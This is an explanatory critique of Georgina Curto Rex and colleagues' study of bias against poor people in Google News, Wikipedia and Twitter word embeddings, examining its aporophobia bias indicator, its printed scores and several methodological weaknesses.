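# Georgina Curto Rex's study of bias against the poor in word embeddings

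## What the study asked, and the ideas it started from

A word embedding is a table that gives each word a list of numbers, which a computer works out from the words that tend to appear near it. Words used in similar contexts get similar numbers, so the table partly reflects how people write about a subject. Curto, Jojoa Acosta and colleagues (2022), in *Are AI systems biased against the poor?*, asked whether unfavourable words lie closer to "poor" than to "rich" in three such tables, made from news articles, Wikipedia and Twitter. They answered yes, and presented the result as the first data showing bias against poor people in AI. The main weakness is that "poor" also means "of low quality", so a word like "mediocre" may lie close to it for reasons unrelated to poverty.

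### The paper and its authors

Georgina Curto Rex, the lead author, worked in Barcelona at the IQS School of Management, part of Universitat Ramon Llull, and at EINA, a school of art and design. The embedding measurements also form part of her doctoral thesis. She wrote the thesis in the IQS ethics department under Flavio Comim, a co-author of the paper, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, an IQS news item on the thesis defence. Comim specialises in development economics and, as IQS notes, has worked for the United Nations Development Programme in Brazil. The other two authors, Mario Fernando Jojoa Acosta and Begoña Garcia-Zapirain, belonged to eVida, a research laboratory at the University of Deusto in Bilbao.

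The journal *AI and Society* accepted the paper in April 2022 and published it online on June 28 of that year. It did not assign the paper to an issue until April 2024 (volume 39, number 2), which is why library records date the paper to 2024. The copyright line includes the words "corrected publication 2022" because a correction on September 15, 2022 added missing information about open-access funding. The correction did not affect the findings.

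### Aporophobia

The idea behind the study comes from Adela Cortina, a Spanish political philosopher who sat on the jury for Curto's thesis. Cortina coined the word "aporophobia", from the Greek *aporos* (poor or without means), for the rejection, aversion, fear and contempt that poor people meet. She does not mean an illness, despite the word's ending. Social Science Space's *Aporophobia* (2023), a review of the English edition of her book, compares the word with "homophobia" and "xenophobia", as a name for a widespread aversion that involves as much contempt as dread. IQS dates the word to 2017, the year Cortina's book came out in Spanish, but Pérez Zafrilla (2026), in *Aporofobia*, traces the concept to newspaper pieces of 1995 and 2000 and treats the book as the place where Cortina gave it a philosophical grounding.

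Cortina coined the word "aporophobia", meaning hostility to the poor, because she thought existing words misdescribed some of what people call xenophobia or racism. Her example is a country that courts wealthy foreign tourists and investors while it turns away refugees and poor migrants, some of them from the same places. Dislike of foreigners as such would fall on both groups. If it falls only on the second, money explains the difference better than nationality or ethnicity does. This doesn't explain all racism, since plenty of people meet racism whatever they earn. But because each kind of hostility can occur without the other, anyone who wants to measure hostility to the poor has to look for it separately.

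Curto and colleagues call bias against the poor "transversal", meaning that it cuts across race, gender and nationality and makes discrimination on those grounds worse. They blame its neglect on a habit of looking at one ground of discrimination at a time, a criticism they take from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. They do not test the claim that bias against the poor is transversal, because they compare "poor" with "rich" but never combine "poor" with a word for a race or a gender. They leave this to later studies.

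The study does take vocabulary directly from Cortina. Comim and two other economists had earlier listed 17 expressions that she associates with the rejection of the poor, among them "disgust", "disregard", "fear", "antipathy" and "aversion". Curto Rex and her co-authors added synonyms, antonyms and related terms to get the favourable and unfavourable words, or attributes, whose distance from "poor" and "rich" they measured.

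### From prejudice to bias, and from bias to action

The study starts from the idea that people have no time to get to know everyone they meet, so they sort others into categories and generalise from experience. When a generalisation goes too far or is wrong, the result is prejudice, and a prejudice about a social category is a stereotype. The study defines bias as prejudice that people pass on through language, which keeps the prejudice alive. Discrimination is the act of excluding someone as a result of prejudice.

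This is a narrower meaning of "bias" than the one common in computer science, where the word often covers any systematic skew in a system's output. It also makes bias harder to show, because an uneven pattern of words counts as bias only if a shared prejudice lies behind it, and an embedding contains only the pattern. The authors therefore treat AI as a mirror, or as the tip of an iceberg. They take a skew in the vectors as a warning of prejudice in society, which social scientists should then investigate. That is a sensible way to use such data, but it is a weaker claim than the one in their abstract, which says that the data "evidences the existence of bias against the poor".

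The researchers rank their unfavourable words by severity, using a scale from the American psychologist Gordon Allport's 1954 book *The Nature of Prejudice*. Allport ranked the ways people act on prejudice, from hostile talk to extermination. He thought that many people never go beyond talk, but that acting at one level makes the next easier to reach.

| Allport's step | What it means | Examples from the study's word list | Number of words, as printed |
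|---|---|---|---|
| Antilocution | Hostile talk about a group | "derision", "denounce", "indifference" | 20 |
| Avoidance | Keeping away from its members | "fear", "disgust", "contempt" | 56 |
| Discrimination | Shutting them out, for instance from jobs or housing | "rejection", "insult", "hate speech" | 27 |
| Physical attack | Violence against them or their property | "hate act", "assault", "intimidation" | 16 |
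| Extermination | Killing them | None | None |

The text of the paper refers to five categories of attitude and action, but the appendix has only four and leaves out extermination. The four printed counts add up to 119, the total the authors give for unfavourable attitudes, so no fifth group of words is missing. They add a group for mere belief below the scale, with 23 unfavourable words such as "inferior", "mediocre" and "substandard". They also give each group a favourable counterpart, in the order belief, communication, acceptance, admiration and aid.

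Curto and colleagues say that these categories are "not sealed compartments", and the sorting is loose. "Insult", "slur" and "hate speech" are all kinds of talk, yet they are listed under discrimination. "Indifference" and "apathy" are listed under hostile talk, though a person can feel either in silence. One of the paper's main results is that bias is stronger in news for words expressing belief and stronger on Twitter for words expressing behaviour, but much of that "behaviour" is speech and feeling. Even the position of "assault" in an embedding depends on the sentences the word appears in, whether their writers were threatening an assault, reporting one or condemning it.

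### Why the authors think the bias matters

Curto Rex and her co-authors trace hostility to the poor to a widely admired ideal, equal opportunity. Welfare states promise it as a way out of poverty, but people who believe everyone has a fair chance to rise may conclude that those who stay poor are to blame for their poverty, and that the rich earned their place by being clever and hard-working. This explanation draws on critics of meritocracy, including Michael Young and Michael Sandel.

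They reply that the fair chance largely doesn't exist. They cite work by the economist Raj Chetty and colleagues, which found that only 7% of Americans in the poorest fifth by income reach the richest fifth in their lifetime. If a person's starting point made no difference, the figure would be 20%. Mobility is even lower in some European countries, including Germany. Americans overestimate their chances of moving up, while Europeans tend to underestimate theirs.

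Curto Rex and her co-authors argue that blaming the poor for their poverty weakens programmes against it. Voters and officials who hold the poor responsible want to know which of them deserve help, so governments have to separate the victims of bad luck from the supposedly undeserving. The researchers see the same logic between countries, where rich ones blame poor ones for their poverty instead of negotiating fairer terms in trade and finance. The stigma also leads poor people to think less of themselves, which makes them more likely to fail. To show how many people are exposed to these effects, the paper cites about 700 million in extreme poverty worldwide and 92.4 million at risk of poverty or social exclusion in the European Union in 2019, a little over a fifth of its population.

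This argument gives a persuasive reason to look for bias against the poor, and there is separate research on several of its parts. The word vectors don't add support for it, however, because the study doesn't measure anyone's belief in equal opportunity or support for welfare. A strong association between "poor" and "inferior" would be just as compatible with another cause. Curto and colleagues also write in the introduction that bias "often" leads to discriminatory behaviour, but in the conclusion that it "inevitably" does, without giving evidence for the stronger claim.

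### How words become vectors

Word2Vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google published in 2013, represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector. The numbers start out random. A program then moves through a huge body of text one word at a time and uses the current word's vector to predict which words appear within a few places of it. (A second version predicts the middle word from its neighbours.) When a prediction is inaccurate, the program adjusts the numbers slightly to improve it. "Needy" and "destitute" occur in similar surroundings, so these adjustments push their vectors in similar directions, even though the program is never given the meaning of either word.

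Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning of Stanford University published GloVe in 2014. It first counts how often each pair of words occurs close together across the whole text. It then fits a vector to each word so that the vectors reproduce those counts. Multiplying two words' vectors number by number, adding up the products and adjusting for how common each word is should give a result close to the logarithm of the pair's count. GloVe's method differs from Word2Vec's, but both are based on the assumption that words found in the same contexts tend to have similar meanings.

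The assumption holds only roughly. Opposites such as "hot" and "cold" appear in very similar sentences, and their vectors are often close. Closeness in an embedding therefore reflects similar surrounding words, and a further argument is needed to draw conclusions about what writers think.

The authors trained no vectors of their own. They downloaded three ready-made sets:

- Google News, made with Word2Vec, covers three million words and phrases with 300 numbers each.
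- The Twitter set, made with GloVe, covers 1.2 million words and comes from two billion English tweets.
- The Wikipedia set, also made with GloVe, covers 400,000 words. Its name is a little misleading, because the training text combined Wikipedia with Gigaword 5, a large archive of news reports. On the paper's own figures Wikipedia supplied about two billion words and Gigaword four billion.

About two thirds of the "Wikipedia" text is journalism, so a comparison of that set with Google News is largely between two collections of news.

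To say how near two words are, the study uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle θ between their vectors A and B:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{A \cdot B}{|A|\,|B|}$$

The top line is the dot product, the sum of products just described. The bottom line is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

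For a two-dimensional example, suppose that "poor" had the vector (3, 4), "rich" had (−3, 4) and "shabby" had (4, 3). Each has length 5, since 3² + 4² = 25. The dot product of "shabby" and "poor" is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, and the angle between them is about 16 degrees. The dot product of "shabby" and "rich" is 4 × (−3) + 3 × 4 = 0, so they are at a right angle. "Shabby" is therefore far closer to "poor" than to "rich". Doubling the vector for "shabby" to (8, 6) would double its dot product with "poor" but leave the cosine at 0.96. The authors prefer the cosine because a vector's length doesn't affect it.

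Real word vectors are seldom so close. Of the 26 unfavourable words for which the paper gives Google News figures, "mediocre" has the highest cosine with "poor", at 0.525, an angle of about 58 degrees. The study converts each cosine into an angle, and its aporophobia bias indicator is a word's angle to "rich" minus its angle to "poor".

Curto and colleagues describe word vectors of this kind as the state of the art in language processing, which was out of date by 2022. Word2Vec and GloVe give each word one fixed vector, so "poor" has the same vector in "poor results" and "poor families". Google's BERT, released in 2018, and the large language models behind today's chatbots also start from a stored vector for each word or piece of a word, but they recalculate it at each layer using the surrounding sentence, so "poor" ends up with a different vector in each phrase. Chatbots are also trained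 further on human judgements of their answers, which changes what they write about poor people in ways that no table of word distances would reveal. The "AI systems" of the paper's title are three such tables, and the study did not test any application that uses them.

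## How the bias was measured and what the numbers were

Curto and colleagues call their procedure the Aporophobia Word Embedding Association Test (AWEAT). They score every word in each of the three embeddings, compare the results, and repeat the measurement with neutral words as a check.

### The word list

*The Multi-dimensions of Aporophobia* (Comim, Borsi and Valerio Mendoza, 2020) drew 17 expressions from Cortina's writing. These grew to a list of 262 words, by the researchers' count.

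The totals printed for each category in the appendix add up to 121 favourable and 142 unfavourable words, or 263. Two categories each list one word fewer than their printed total, so the appendix has 261 entries. About twenty of those are repeats ("disgust" appears twice under avoidance), which leaves roughly 240 different words. The miscounts and repeats don't affect the results, because the study scores each word separately and never averages the scores.

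A bigger problem is that some words are on the wrong list. "Calmness" is on both the favourable and the unfavourable list. "Innocuous" is favourable, but its near-synonym "inoffensive" is unfavourable. "Physical protection" is listed under physical attack. "Carelessness", "defence" and "independence" are unfavourable in the appendix but favourable in the table of results. It looks as though thesaurus entries were added without being checked. Most of the misplaced words have no printed score, so they don't visibly affect the results, but "independence" has one, which matters below.

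### Turning cosines into a score

In the formula for the aporophobia bias indicator, or ABI, arccos turns each cosine into an angle in radians (a right angle is about 1.571):

$$\text{ABI}(w) = \arccos(\cos(w, \text{rich})) - \arccos(\cos(w, \text{poor}))$$

In the Google News embeddings, "substandard" has a cosine of 0.519 with "poor", an angle of 1.025 radians (about 59 degrees). Its cosine with "rich" is 0.066, an angle of 1.505 radians (about 86 degrees). The ABI is the angle with "rich" minus the angle with "poor", which here is 1.505 − 1.025 = 0.480. A positive score means the word is closer to "poor", and a negative score means it is closer to "rich".

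Curto and her co-authors say the main advantage of radians is that one distance can be subtracted from the other, but cosines can also be subtracted, with almost the same result. For "substandard" the difference in cosines is 0.453. Ranking the 26 unfavourable words in the printed table by this difference gives the same order as radians, except that "rudeness" and "annoyance", which are nearly tied, change places. The results are similar because most of the angles are close to a right angle, where a change in the angle changes its cosine by almost the same amount.

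The ABI is a relative score, so a word can lie close to "poor" and still get a low one. "Happy" has a cosine of 0.212 with "poor", higher than those of 19 of the 26 unfavourable words, including "disgust", "fear" and "hostile". Its ABI is only 0.032 because it is almost as close to "rich". Subtracting the cosine with "rich" is useful because it removes whatever "poor" and "rich" have in common, such as being short, everyday adjectives. But a high ABI can also partly reflect distance from "rich". "Displeasure" scores 0.226 partly because its cosine with "rich" is slightly below zero.

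### What the original test has that the ABI lacks

AWEAT was modeled on the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published in 2017 in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They adapted it from the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair one idea with another. An earlier version of the paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), sets out the mathematics.

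WEAT needs two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attributes, A and B. In one of its first trials X was 25 flowers, Y was 25 insects, A was 25 pleasant words and B was 25 unpleasant ones. (The unpleasant words, taken from a psychology experiment, included "poverty".) Each target word w first gets a score for how much closer it is, on average, to A than to B:

$$s(w, A, B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

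The effect size is the gap between the two sets' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores, which measures how spread out they are:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x, A, B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y, A, B)}{\text{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w, A, B)}$$

*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, 2023) gives a small example in which "he" and "man" score 0.5 and 0.3 on stereotypically male attributes against female ones, while "she" and "woman" score −0.3 and −0.6. The averages are 0.4 and −0.45, so the gap is 0.85. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the four scores, about 0.44, gives an effect size of about 1.9, where the maximum is 2. The flowers and insects comparison had an effect size of 1.50.

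WEAT also includes a significance test. A computer splits the target words into two equal-sized sets in every possible way and counts how often the gap is larger than the original one. If that almost never happens, the original gap probably reflects a real pattern.

AWEAT has one word in each target set, so it does not divide by the spread or test for significance. With one word on each side, such as "poor" and "rich", the WEAT effect size would always be 2 or −2 unless the two scores were exactly equal. A significance test that reshuffles the targets would be uninformative, because two words can be arranged in only two ways.

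Caliskan-Islam and colleagues designed WEAT to compare sets of words because most words have several meanings, which makes a comparison between two single words "noisy". Using a small set of related words reduces the influence of unwanted meanings. They say that even finding "programmer" closer to "man" than to "woman" only hints at a stereotype and is "far from conclusive". The sets for "poor" and "rich" could have included words such as "needy" and "wealthy". Curto and colleagues acknowledge the problem of multiple meanings and recommend that later studies add terms such as "homeless" and "unemployed".

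A significance test wouldn't have settled the matter, though. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak argue that tests like WEAT overstate certainty because they treat averages of many word comparisons as raw data. In their simulations, data with no built-in bias could easily produce results similar to those researchers had taken as evidence of bias. They also criticise short word lists and the lack of neutral words for comparison. AWEAT does better on those points because it has a long list and a neutral control, and it also includes scores for individual words.

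### The Google News results

Curto and her co-authors divide the range of ABI scores, from about −0.14 to about 0.5, into four bands of equal width, with boundaries at 0.02, 0.18 and 0.34. They call the bands quartiles and cite the Human Development Index as their model, but the bands don't each contain a quarter of the words, as quartiles would. The table shows all the usable scores they printed for Google News, with the unfavourable words sorted into these bands.

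| Group | Words and their ABI |
|---|---|
| Unfavourable, very high bias (above 0.34) | substandard 0.480, dreadful 0.411, mediocre 0.395 |
| Unfavourable, high bias (0.18 to 0.34) | inferior 0.303, indifference 0.250, displeasure 0.226, humiliating 0.225, abhorrent 0.213, disgust 0.210, disrespect 0.183 |
| Unfavourable, medium bias (0.02 to 0.18) | disregard 0.178, fear 0.156, irritation 0.142, hostile 0.141, rudeness 0.139, annoyance 0.138, disgusting 0.129, hostility 0.092, rejection 0.062, contempt 0.057, hate 0.056, insult 0.043, aversion 0.037, hate act 0.031, hate speech 0.020 |
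| Unfavourable, low bias (below 0.02) | antipathy 0.007 |
| Favourable, nearer to "poor" | sympathy 0.152, politeness 0.064, pleasing 0.053, goodwill 0.049, cordiality 0.036, happy 0.032, fearless 0.032, pride 0.017, friendliness 0.003 |
| Favourable, nearer to "rich" | affection −0.006, liked −0.011, delight −0.012, desire −0.012, pleasant −0.019, acceptation −0.051, appreciation −0.071, independence −0.075, love −0.078, delightful −0.085, flattery −0.086, friendly −0.090, endorsement −0.107, taste −0.117, pleasure −0.126, attractive −0.140 |

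All 26 unfavourable words lie nearer to "poor". If "independence" counted as unfavourable, as it does in the appendix, it would be the one exception.

The researchers describe "antipathy", "hate speech" and "hate act" as low bias, but by their own boundaries only "antipathy" qualifies. "Hate speech" is just above 0.02, and "hate act" is clearly in the medium band. The mistake affects only the labels. The bands carry little information because, as the researchers say, they depend on which words are on the list. The lowest band also includes every word that leans towards "rich", so "attractive" would be classed as showing low bias against the poor.

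The four highest-scoring words, "substandard", "dreadful", "mediocre" and "inferior", are common descriptions of bad quality. The words closest to Cortina's definition of aporophobia score much lower, with "fear" at 0.156 and "rejection", "contempt" and "aversion" all below 0.07. Curto and colleagues note that words for hostile acts lie almost as near to "rich" as to "poor". They also warn that the ABI measures how strong an association is, not how serious. For example, "substandard" has the highest score but is milder than "insult".

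Small differences between scores deserve little weight, because closely related words can score differently. "Disgust" scores 0.210 and "disgusting" 0.129. "Friendliness" leans very slightly towards "poor", while "friendly" leans towards "rich" by 0.090.

Of the favourable words, nine are nearer to "poor" and sixteen are nearer to "rich". Curto and her co-authors argue that six of the nine, "sympathy", "politeness", "pleasing", "goodwill", "cordiality" and "friendliness", suit the subservience that people expect of the poor, and so reinforce a stereotype of inferiority. This is possible, but it leaves out the other three, "fearless", "pride" and "happy", which don't suggest subservience. "Sympathy", which scored highest of the nine, could be nearer to "poor" simply because writers express sympathy for poor people.

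To interpret the words nearer to "rich", such as "attractive", "pleasure" and "taste", the researchers draw on the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who wrote that the upper classes use taste to set themselves apart. They suggest the pattern could be a sign of "plutofilia", an excessive admiration of the rich. Allport thought that people must overvalue what they love before they can undervalue its opposite, so on this view admiring the rich comes before despising the poor. Together, the two readings allow a favourable word to count as evidence of bias whether it is nearer to "rich" or to "poor".

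The printed scores allow a rough WEAT calculation if the roles are swapped, so that the unfavourable and favourable words are the two target sets and "poor" and "rich" are the attributes. The 26 unfavourable words have an average ABI of 0.166, the 25 favourable words average −0.026, and the standard deviation of all 51 is 0.139. The effect size is therefore about 1.4, not far below the figure for flowers and insects, so the contrast between the two lists is large, at least for the words in the table.

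### The neutral words

As a check, the researchers measured 166 neutral words, including the names of plants, animals and planets. Each leaned slightly towards either "poor" or "rich", but only four (2%) had an ABI of around 0.1 or more. In the table above, 17 of the 26 unfavourable words and 5 of the 25 favourable ones pass 0.1 in either direction.

The unfavourable scores are well above the usual level for neutral words. However, the paper doesn't list the neutral words or their scores, or name the four exceptions, so readers can't tell what kinds of word score furthest from zero when prejudice isn't the cause.

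### Comparing news, Wikipedia and Twitter

To compare embeddings, Curto Rex and her co-authors subtracted a word's ABI in one embedding from its ABI in another, and called the result the comparative ABI, or CABI. They found that "substandard", "mediocre" and "inferior" lean more strongly towards "poor" in Google News than on Twitter, while "hate speech", "aversion", "rejection", "insult" and "contempt" do so more on Twitter. They hadn't expected the first result, since journalists and other professionals write most of the news. Belief words also scored higher in Google News than in Wikipedia, though less consistently. Words for hostile acts scored higher on Twitter than in Wikipedia, while belief words scored higher in Wikipedia or about the same.

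The paper describes the five words that score higher on Twitter as belonging to Allport's steps of discrimination and physical attack. But its appendix lists four of them under discrimination, "contempt" under avoidance, and none under physical attack.

These comparisons appear only as bar charts, without the numbers, but the charts' scales limit how large the differences can be. Twitter's lead on any word is at most 0.2 over Google News and 0.1 over Wikipedia. The second limit is not much larger than the gap between "disgust" and "disgusting". The result for belief words looks stronger, because the chart comparing Twitter with Wikipedia extends much further in Wikipedia's favour, to 0.5.

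Differences between Google News and the Wikipedia or Twitter vectors could also be due to the method instead of the writers, because the Google News vectors come from Word2Vec and the other two sets from GloVe. The number of dimensions matters too. The Google News vectors have 300, while the Wikipedia ones come in versions with 50, 100, 200 or 300 and the Twitter ones in versions with 25, 50, 100 or 200. The paper doesn't specify which versions it used. Two vectors pointing in random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.06 either side of zero in 300 dimensions, but about 0.2 in 25, so scores from a smaller embedding would tend to be larger even if nothing else differed. Since no Twitter version has 300 dimensions, the comparison between Twitter and Google News must have used vectors with different numbers of dimensions.

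*Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) had already tested whether the biases found in the original WEAT study held across different embedding methods and kinds of text, because that study relied mainly on one method and one English text collection. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, summarising earlier work that extended WEAT to several languages, report that the size of the bias varied greatly between embedding models, and that embeddings made from social media were less biased than those made from Wikipedia. However, when Caliskan-Islam and colleagues scored occupations by gender in both GloVe and Word2Vec, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.88. The ranking of words may therefore carry over from one method to another better than the size of their scores, but CABI depends on size.

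The embeddings may also differ in how they represent "hate speech", with one having a vector for the whole phrase and another only a combination of two word vectors. The Google News set includes vectors for some phrases, but Caliskan-Islam and colleagues note that the GloVe set they used has none. If the Twitter and Wikipedia sets also lack them, Curto and her co-authors must have built a vector for "hate speech" from those for "hate" and "speech", perhaps by averaging the two. They don't explain what they did.

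### Errors and gaps in the printed record

Four of the favourable words in the published table, "courageous", "self-assurance", "carelessness" and "defence", have a cosine of exactly 1 with both "poor" and "rich". If those values were correct, "poor" and "rich" would point in the same direction, and every other word would also have an ABI of zero. The likely cause is a failed lookup that left a default value in the table, though it is odd that a lookup in a set of three million words and phrases would fail on "courageous". The table and averages above therefore exclude the four words. They don't affect the unfavourable results, but their ABIs of zero could be mistaken for evidence that some favourable words are neutral between rich and poor.

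Curto and colleagues write that the Google News text has about 100 million words, but Google gives the figure as about 100 billion on its own *word2vec* page. They also write that the Wikipedia text has two billion words from 4,400 million pages, which would be less than half a word per page. Both are slips in describing files that other people had made, and they don't affect the scores.

The methods section lists FastText, a third way of making embeddings, among the techniques used, but the paper reports no FastText scores. The section also gives equations for analogies of the form "rich is to this word as poor is to which?", but the paper reports no results for them.

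The gaps in the word scores are more serious than any of these slips. The authors give full figures only for Google News, and for only 55 of the 262 words. They don't explain how they chose the 26 unfavourable words in the table from the 142 they counted. The omitted words include "weighty", "challenger" and "inoffensive", and there is no obvious reason why these would lie nearer to "poor". The statement that every unfavourable word leans towards "poor" is therefore true of the table but may not be true of the full list. The authors offer supplementary files on request, and anyone can download the embeddings and calculate the missing scores, although for Twitter and Wikipedia they would have to guess which version to use.

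## Whether closeness to the word "poor" shows bias against poor people

Curto and colleagues go from word distances to prejudice without setting out the steps between them. Written out, their argument runs like this:

1. Unfavourable words lie nearer to "poor" than to "rich" in the vectors.
2. They lie there because of how people write about poor people.
3. Writing of that kind expresses prejudice.
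4. AI systems built on the vectors carry the prejudice on.

Someone can accept any of these claims and still reject the next, and the evidence gets thinner further down the list.

### How firm the distances are

All 26 unfavourable words in the printed Google News table are nearer to "poor" than to "rich", but a cosine depends partly on how common the words are. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) proved this for Word2Vec and GloVe under idealised conditions in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*. Suppose a word is equally associated with "poor" and "rich", so that training gives it the same positive dot product with both. The cosine divides that product by the length of the vector for "poor" or "rich". Common words tend to have longer vectors, so the word is nearer to whichever of the two is rarer.

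Curto and her co-authors don't report how common "poor" and "rich" are in the news text, but the cosines they publish limit how far this objection applies. The cosine of "substandard" with "poor" is almost eight times its cosine with "rich", and the vectors for two everyday words are very unlikely to differ that much in length. For "hate speech" the ratio is only 1.15, and for "antipathy" it is 1.10. If the vector for "rich" were 15% longer than the one for "poor", that alone could produce both scores. A difference in length can't explain why many favourable words lean towards "rich", though, because it shifts the scores of nearly all words in the same direction. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the high scores, but it may undermine those of several words for hatred.

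The choice of word pair also matters. Ethayarajh and colleagues found "door" more male than "curtain" when they compared both with "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they used "man" and "woman". A pair such as "needy" and "affluent" might similarly reorder the aporophobia table, and the study has no second pair as a check.

### Hostility to people, or low quality

One explanation for the closeness to "poor" is that people write about the poor with disdain. Another is that "poor" also means "of low quality". Critics use "poor" and "mediocre" in similar sentences about performances, so the two words get similar vectors regardless of people's attitudes towards the poor.

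If hostility to people were the main cause of the scores, words for hostility should rank high. If the main cause were the use of "poor" to mean low quality, words for bad quality should rank at the top and words for hatred of people near the bottom. The published ranking broadly fits the second explanation. The top four words, from "substandard" to "inferior", have an average ABI of 0.397. The nine lowest, from "hostility" down to "antipathy", all concern hostility or rejection and average 0.045.

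"Humiliating" (0.225), "disgust" (0.210) and "fear" (0.156) score higher than the quality sense of "poor" would suggest. Sports reports of humiliating defeats after poor performances may explain the first, and business reports of investors fearing poor results may explain the third. "Disgust" is harder to explain, because it scores higher than "disgusting", the word people use for bad food. Without the top four, the other 22 unfavourable words still average 0.124, compared with −0.026 for the favourable ones. Part of this gap may arise because "poor" is a term of disapproval and so resembles other disapproving words, but the scores don't rule out some hostility as well.

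The low scores for words of hatred don't show goodwill either. A writer who despises poor people is more likely to call them lazy than to use the word "contempt". The study itself describes the prejudice as blaming the poor for failing to rise. That description suggests testing words like "lazy" and "undeserving", but neither is on the study's list.

The neutral words don't help decide between the explanations. The name of a planet expresses neither bad quality nor contempt, so both explanations predict a score near zero. Words that criticise things but hardly ever people, such as "shoddy", "blurry" or "leaky", would be a more useful control. If those scored as high as "mediocre", the "low quality" sense of "poor" would be enough to explain the top of the table.

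Curto and colleagues also take the slight lean of every neutral word as proof that "we live in a market economy", where every term has some economic association. But nearly every word would lean slightly toward one or the other of almost any two words, such as "spoon" and "cloud".

### The authors' reply

Because "poor" has more than one meaning, Curto Rex and coauthors asked readers to treat the findings with caution. They also hoped to train their own embedding later and compare whole sentences, which would help separate the meanings.

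But they reply that even if "poor" has bad connotations outside economic matters, someone should ask why. They compare this to race, where the Implicit Association Test shows good connotations for "white" and bad ones for "black".

The comparison doesn't quite work. In the race version of that test, people sort pleasant and unpleasant words together with pictures of white and Black faces, as van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues explain in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (2022). The test measures reactions to people, so the connotations of colour words, as in "black mark", don't affect the results. A matching test for poverty would also need to show people who are recognisably poor, or at least use words that refer only to them.

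The word "poor" could have come to mean "bad" without any contempt for poor people. Poor soil lacks nutrients and poor light lacks brightness, much as poor people lack money, so the two senses may share the idea of lack. Contempt for the poor may also have contributed, and historians of English could look for evidence of it. Even if they found some, a pilot who reports poor visibility today would not be expressing contempt for poor people.

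The reply's strongest point is that a program that uses the same vector for "poor" in "poor families" and "poor workmanship" may treat the families as inferior even if no writer meant that. This fault would be worth fixing, but it would come from combining several senses of "poor" in one vector and would not show prejudice in society.

### Whether news and Twitter can be compared

The contrast between news and Twitter depends on comparing the sizes of angles in different embeddings. *The SAME score* (2022) compares bias sizes across embeddings only after proving that its own measure allows it. According to *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021), tests like WEAT began as a way to show that bias exists, and researchers only later used them to compare embeddings.

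ABI scores from different embeddings aren't on a common scale, because a word's ABI can't exceed the angle between "poor" and "rich", which can differ between embeddings. If that angle were 60 degrees in one embedding and 45 in another, the highest possible scores would be 1.05 and 0.79 radians. Curto and her co-authors don't report the angle for any of their three embeddings.

The training method can change angles too. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies simple linear models that learn from the products of two sets of vectors. In word embeddings, these would be the vectors for words and the vectors for their neighbours. Doubling the first number in every word vector and halving the first number in every neighbour vector leaves all the products unchanged, so the model makes the same predictions. But it changes the angles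 between the word vectors.

In the earlier example, with "poor" at (3, 4), "rich" at (−3, 4) and "shabby" at (4, 3), "shabby" has an ABI of 1.29. Doubling the first coordinate changes the vectors to (6, 4), (−6, 4) and (8, 3) and raises its ABI to 1.97. In an extreme case, Steck and colleagues found a solution in which every item had a cosine of zero with every other item. Another common training method gave a single answer. Their proof covers only linear models, so it doesn't extend to Word2Vec and GloVe, although these also fit products of two sets of vectors. In practice, the nearest neighbours in Word2Vec and GloVe usually make sense.

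Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*. They tested seven models, including the Google News vectors and the 100-dimensional version of the Wikipedia vectors. Word vectors often cluster in a few directions, so even unrelated words have a fairly high cosine. In the Wikipedia set, randomly sampled vectors had an average cosine of 0.19, higher than the cosine of "disgust", "fear" or "contempt" with "poor" in Google News.

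Ono and colleagues then transformed the vectors in each of seven models so that they spread evenly in all directions, and reran ten standard WEAT tests on each model. More than 30% of the 70 results gained or lost statistical significance, and some effects grew while others shrank. That percentage combines all seven models, some of which are far more crowded than the Wikipedia set. The ABI subtracts one angle from another, which removes the effect of crowding only if it is equal for "poor" and "rich".

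A simpler problem is that the contrast between Google News and Twitter could arise merely because the Twitter scores are bunched closer together. The three words that lean more strongly towards "poor" in Google News, "substandard", "mediocre" and "inferior", all score above 0.3 there. The five that lean more strongly on Twitter, such as "hate speech" and "insult", all score below 0.07 in Google News. Suppose every Twitter score were half the Google News score plus 0.08. "Substandard" would then fall from 0.48 in Google News to 0.32 on Twitter, while "hate speech" would rise from 0.02 to 0.09. News would seem more biased in its beliefs and Twitter in its behaviour, even though every Twitter score came from the same formula.

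The contrast therefore doesn't support a conclusion about journalists and Twitter users. A fair comparison would use one training method, one vector size and similar amounts of text. Van Loon and colleagues did roughly this for 214 American metropolitan areas. They trained one Word2Vec model on a million tweets from all the areas, then continued training it separately on 500,000 tweets from each area, and averaged five runs.

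### Describing hardship and expressing prejudice

If unfavourable words still lay near "poor" after its "low-quality" sense was removed, some of that closeness would come from sentences that describe hardship, such as a report that poor families live in fear of eviction. Some would come from sentences about prejudice, such as a charity's complaint that officials treat the poor with contempt, and writing of this kind may well put "contempt" near "poor" more often than contemptuous writing does.

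Disliking poverty is also different from disliking poor people. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) includes "pobreza" (poverty) in its Spanish list of unpleasant words, alongside the words for cancer and war. Few people would call that prejudice against the poor, just as few would call listing cancer prejudice against cancer patients.

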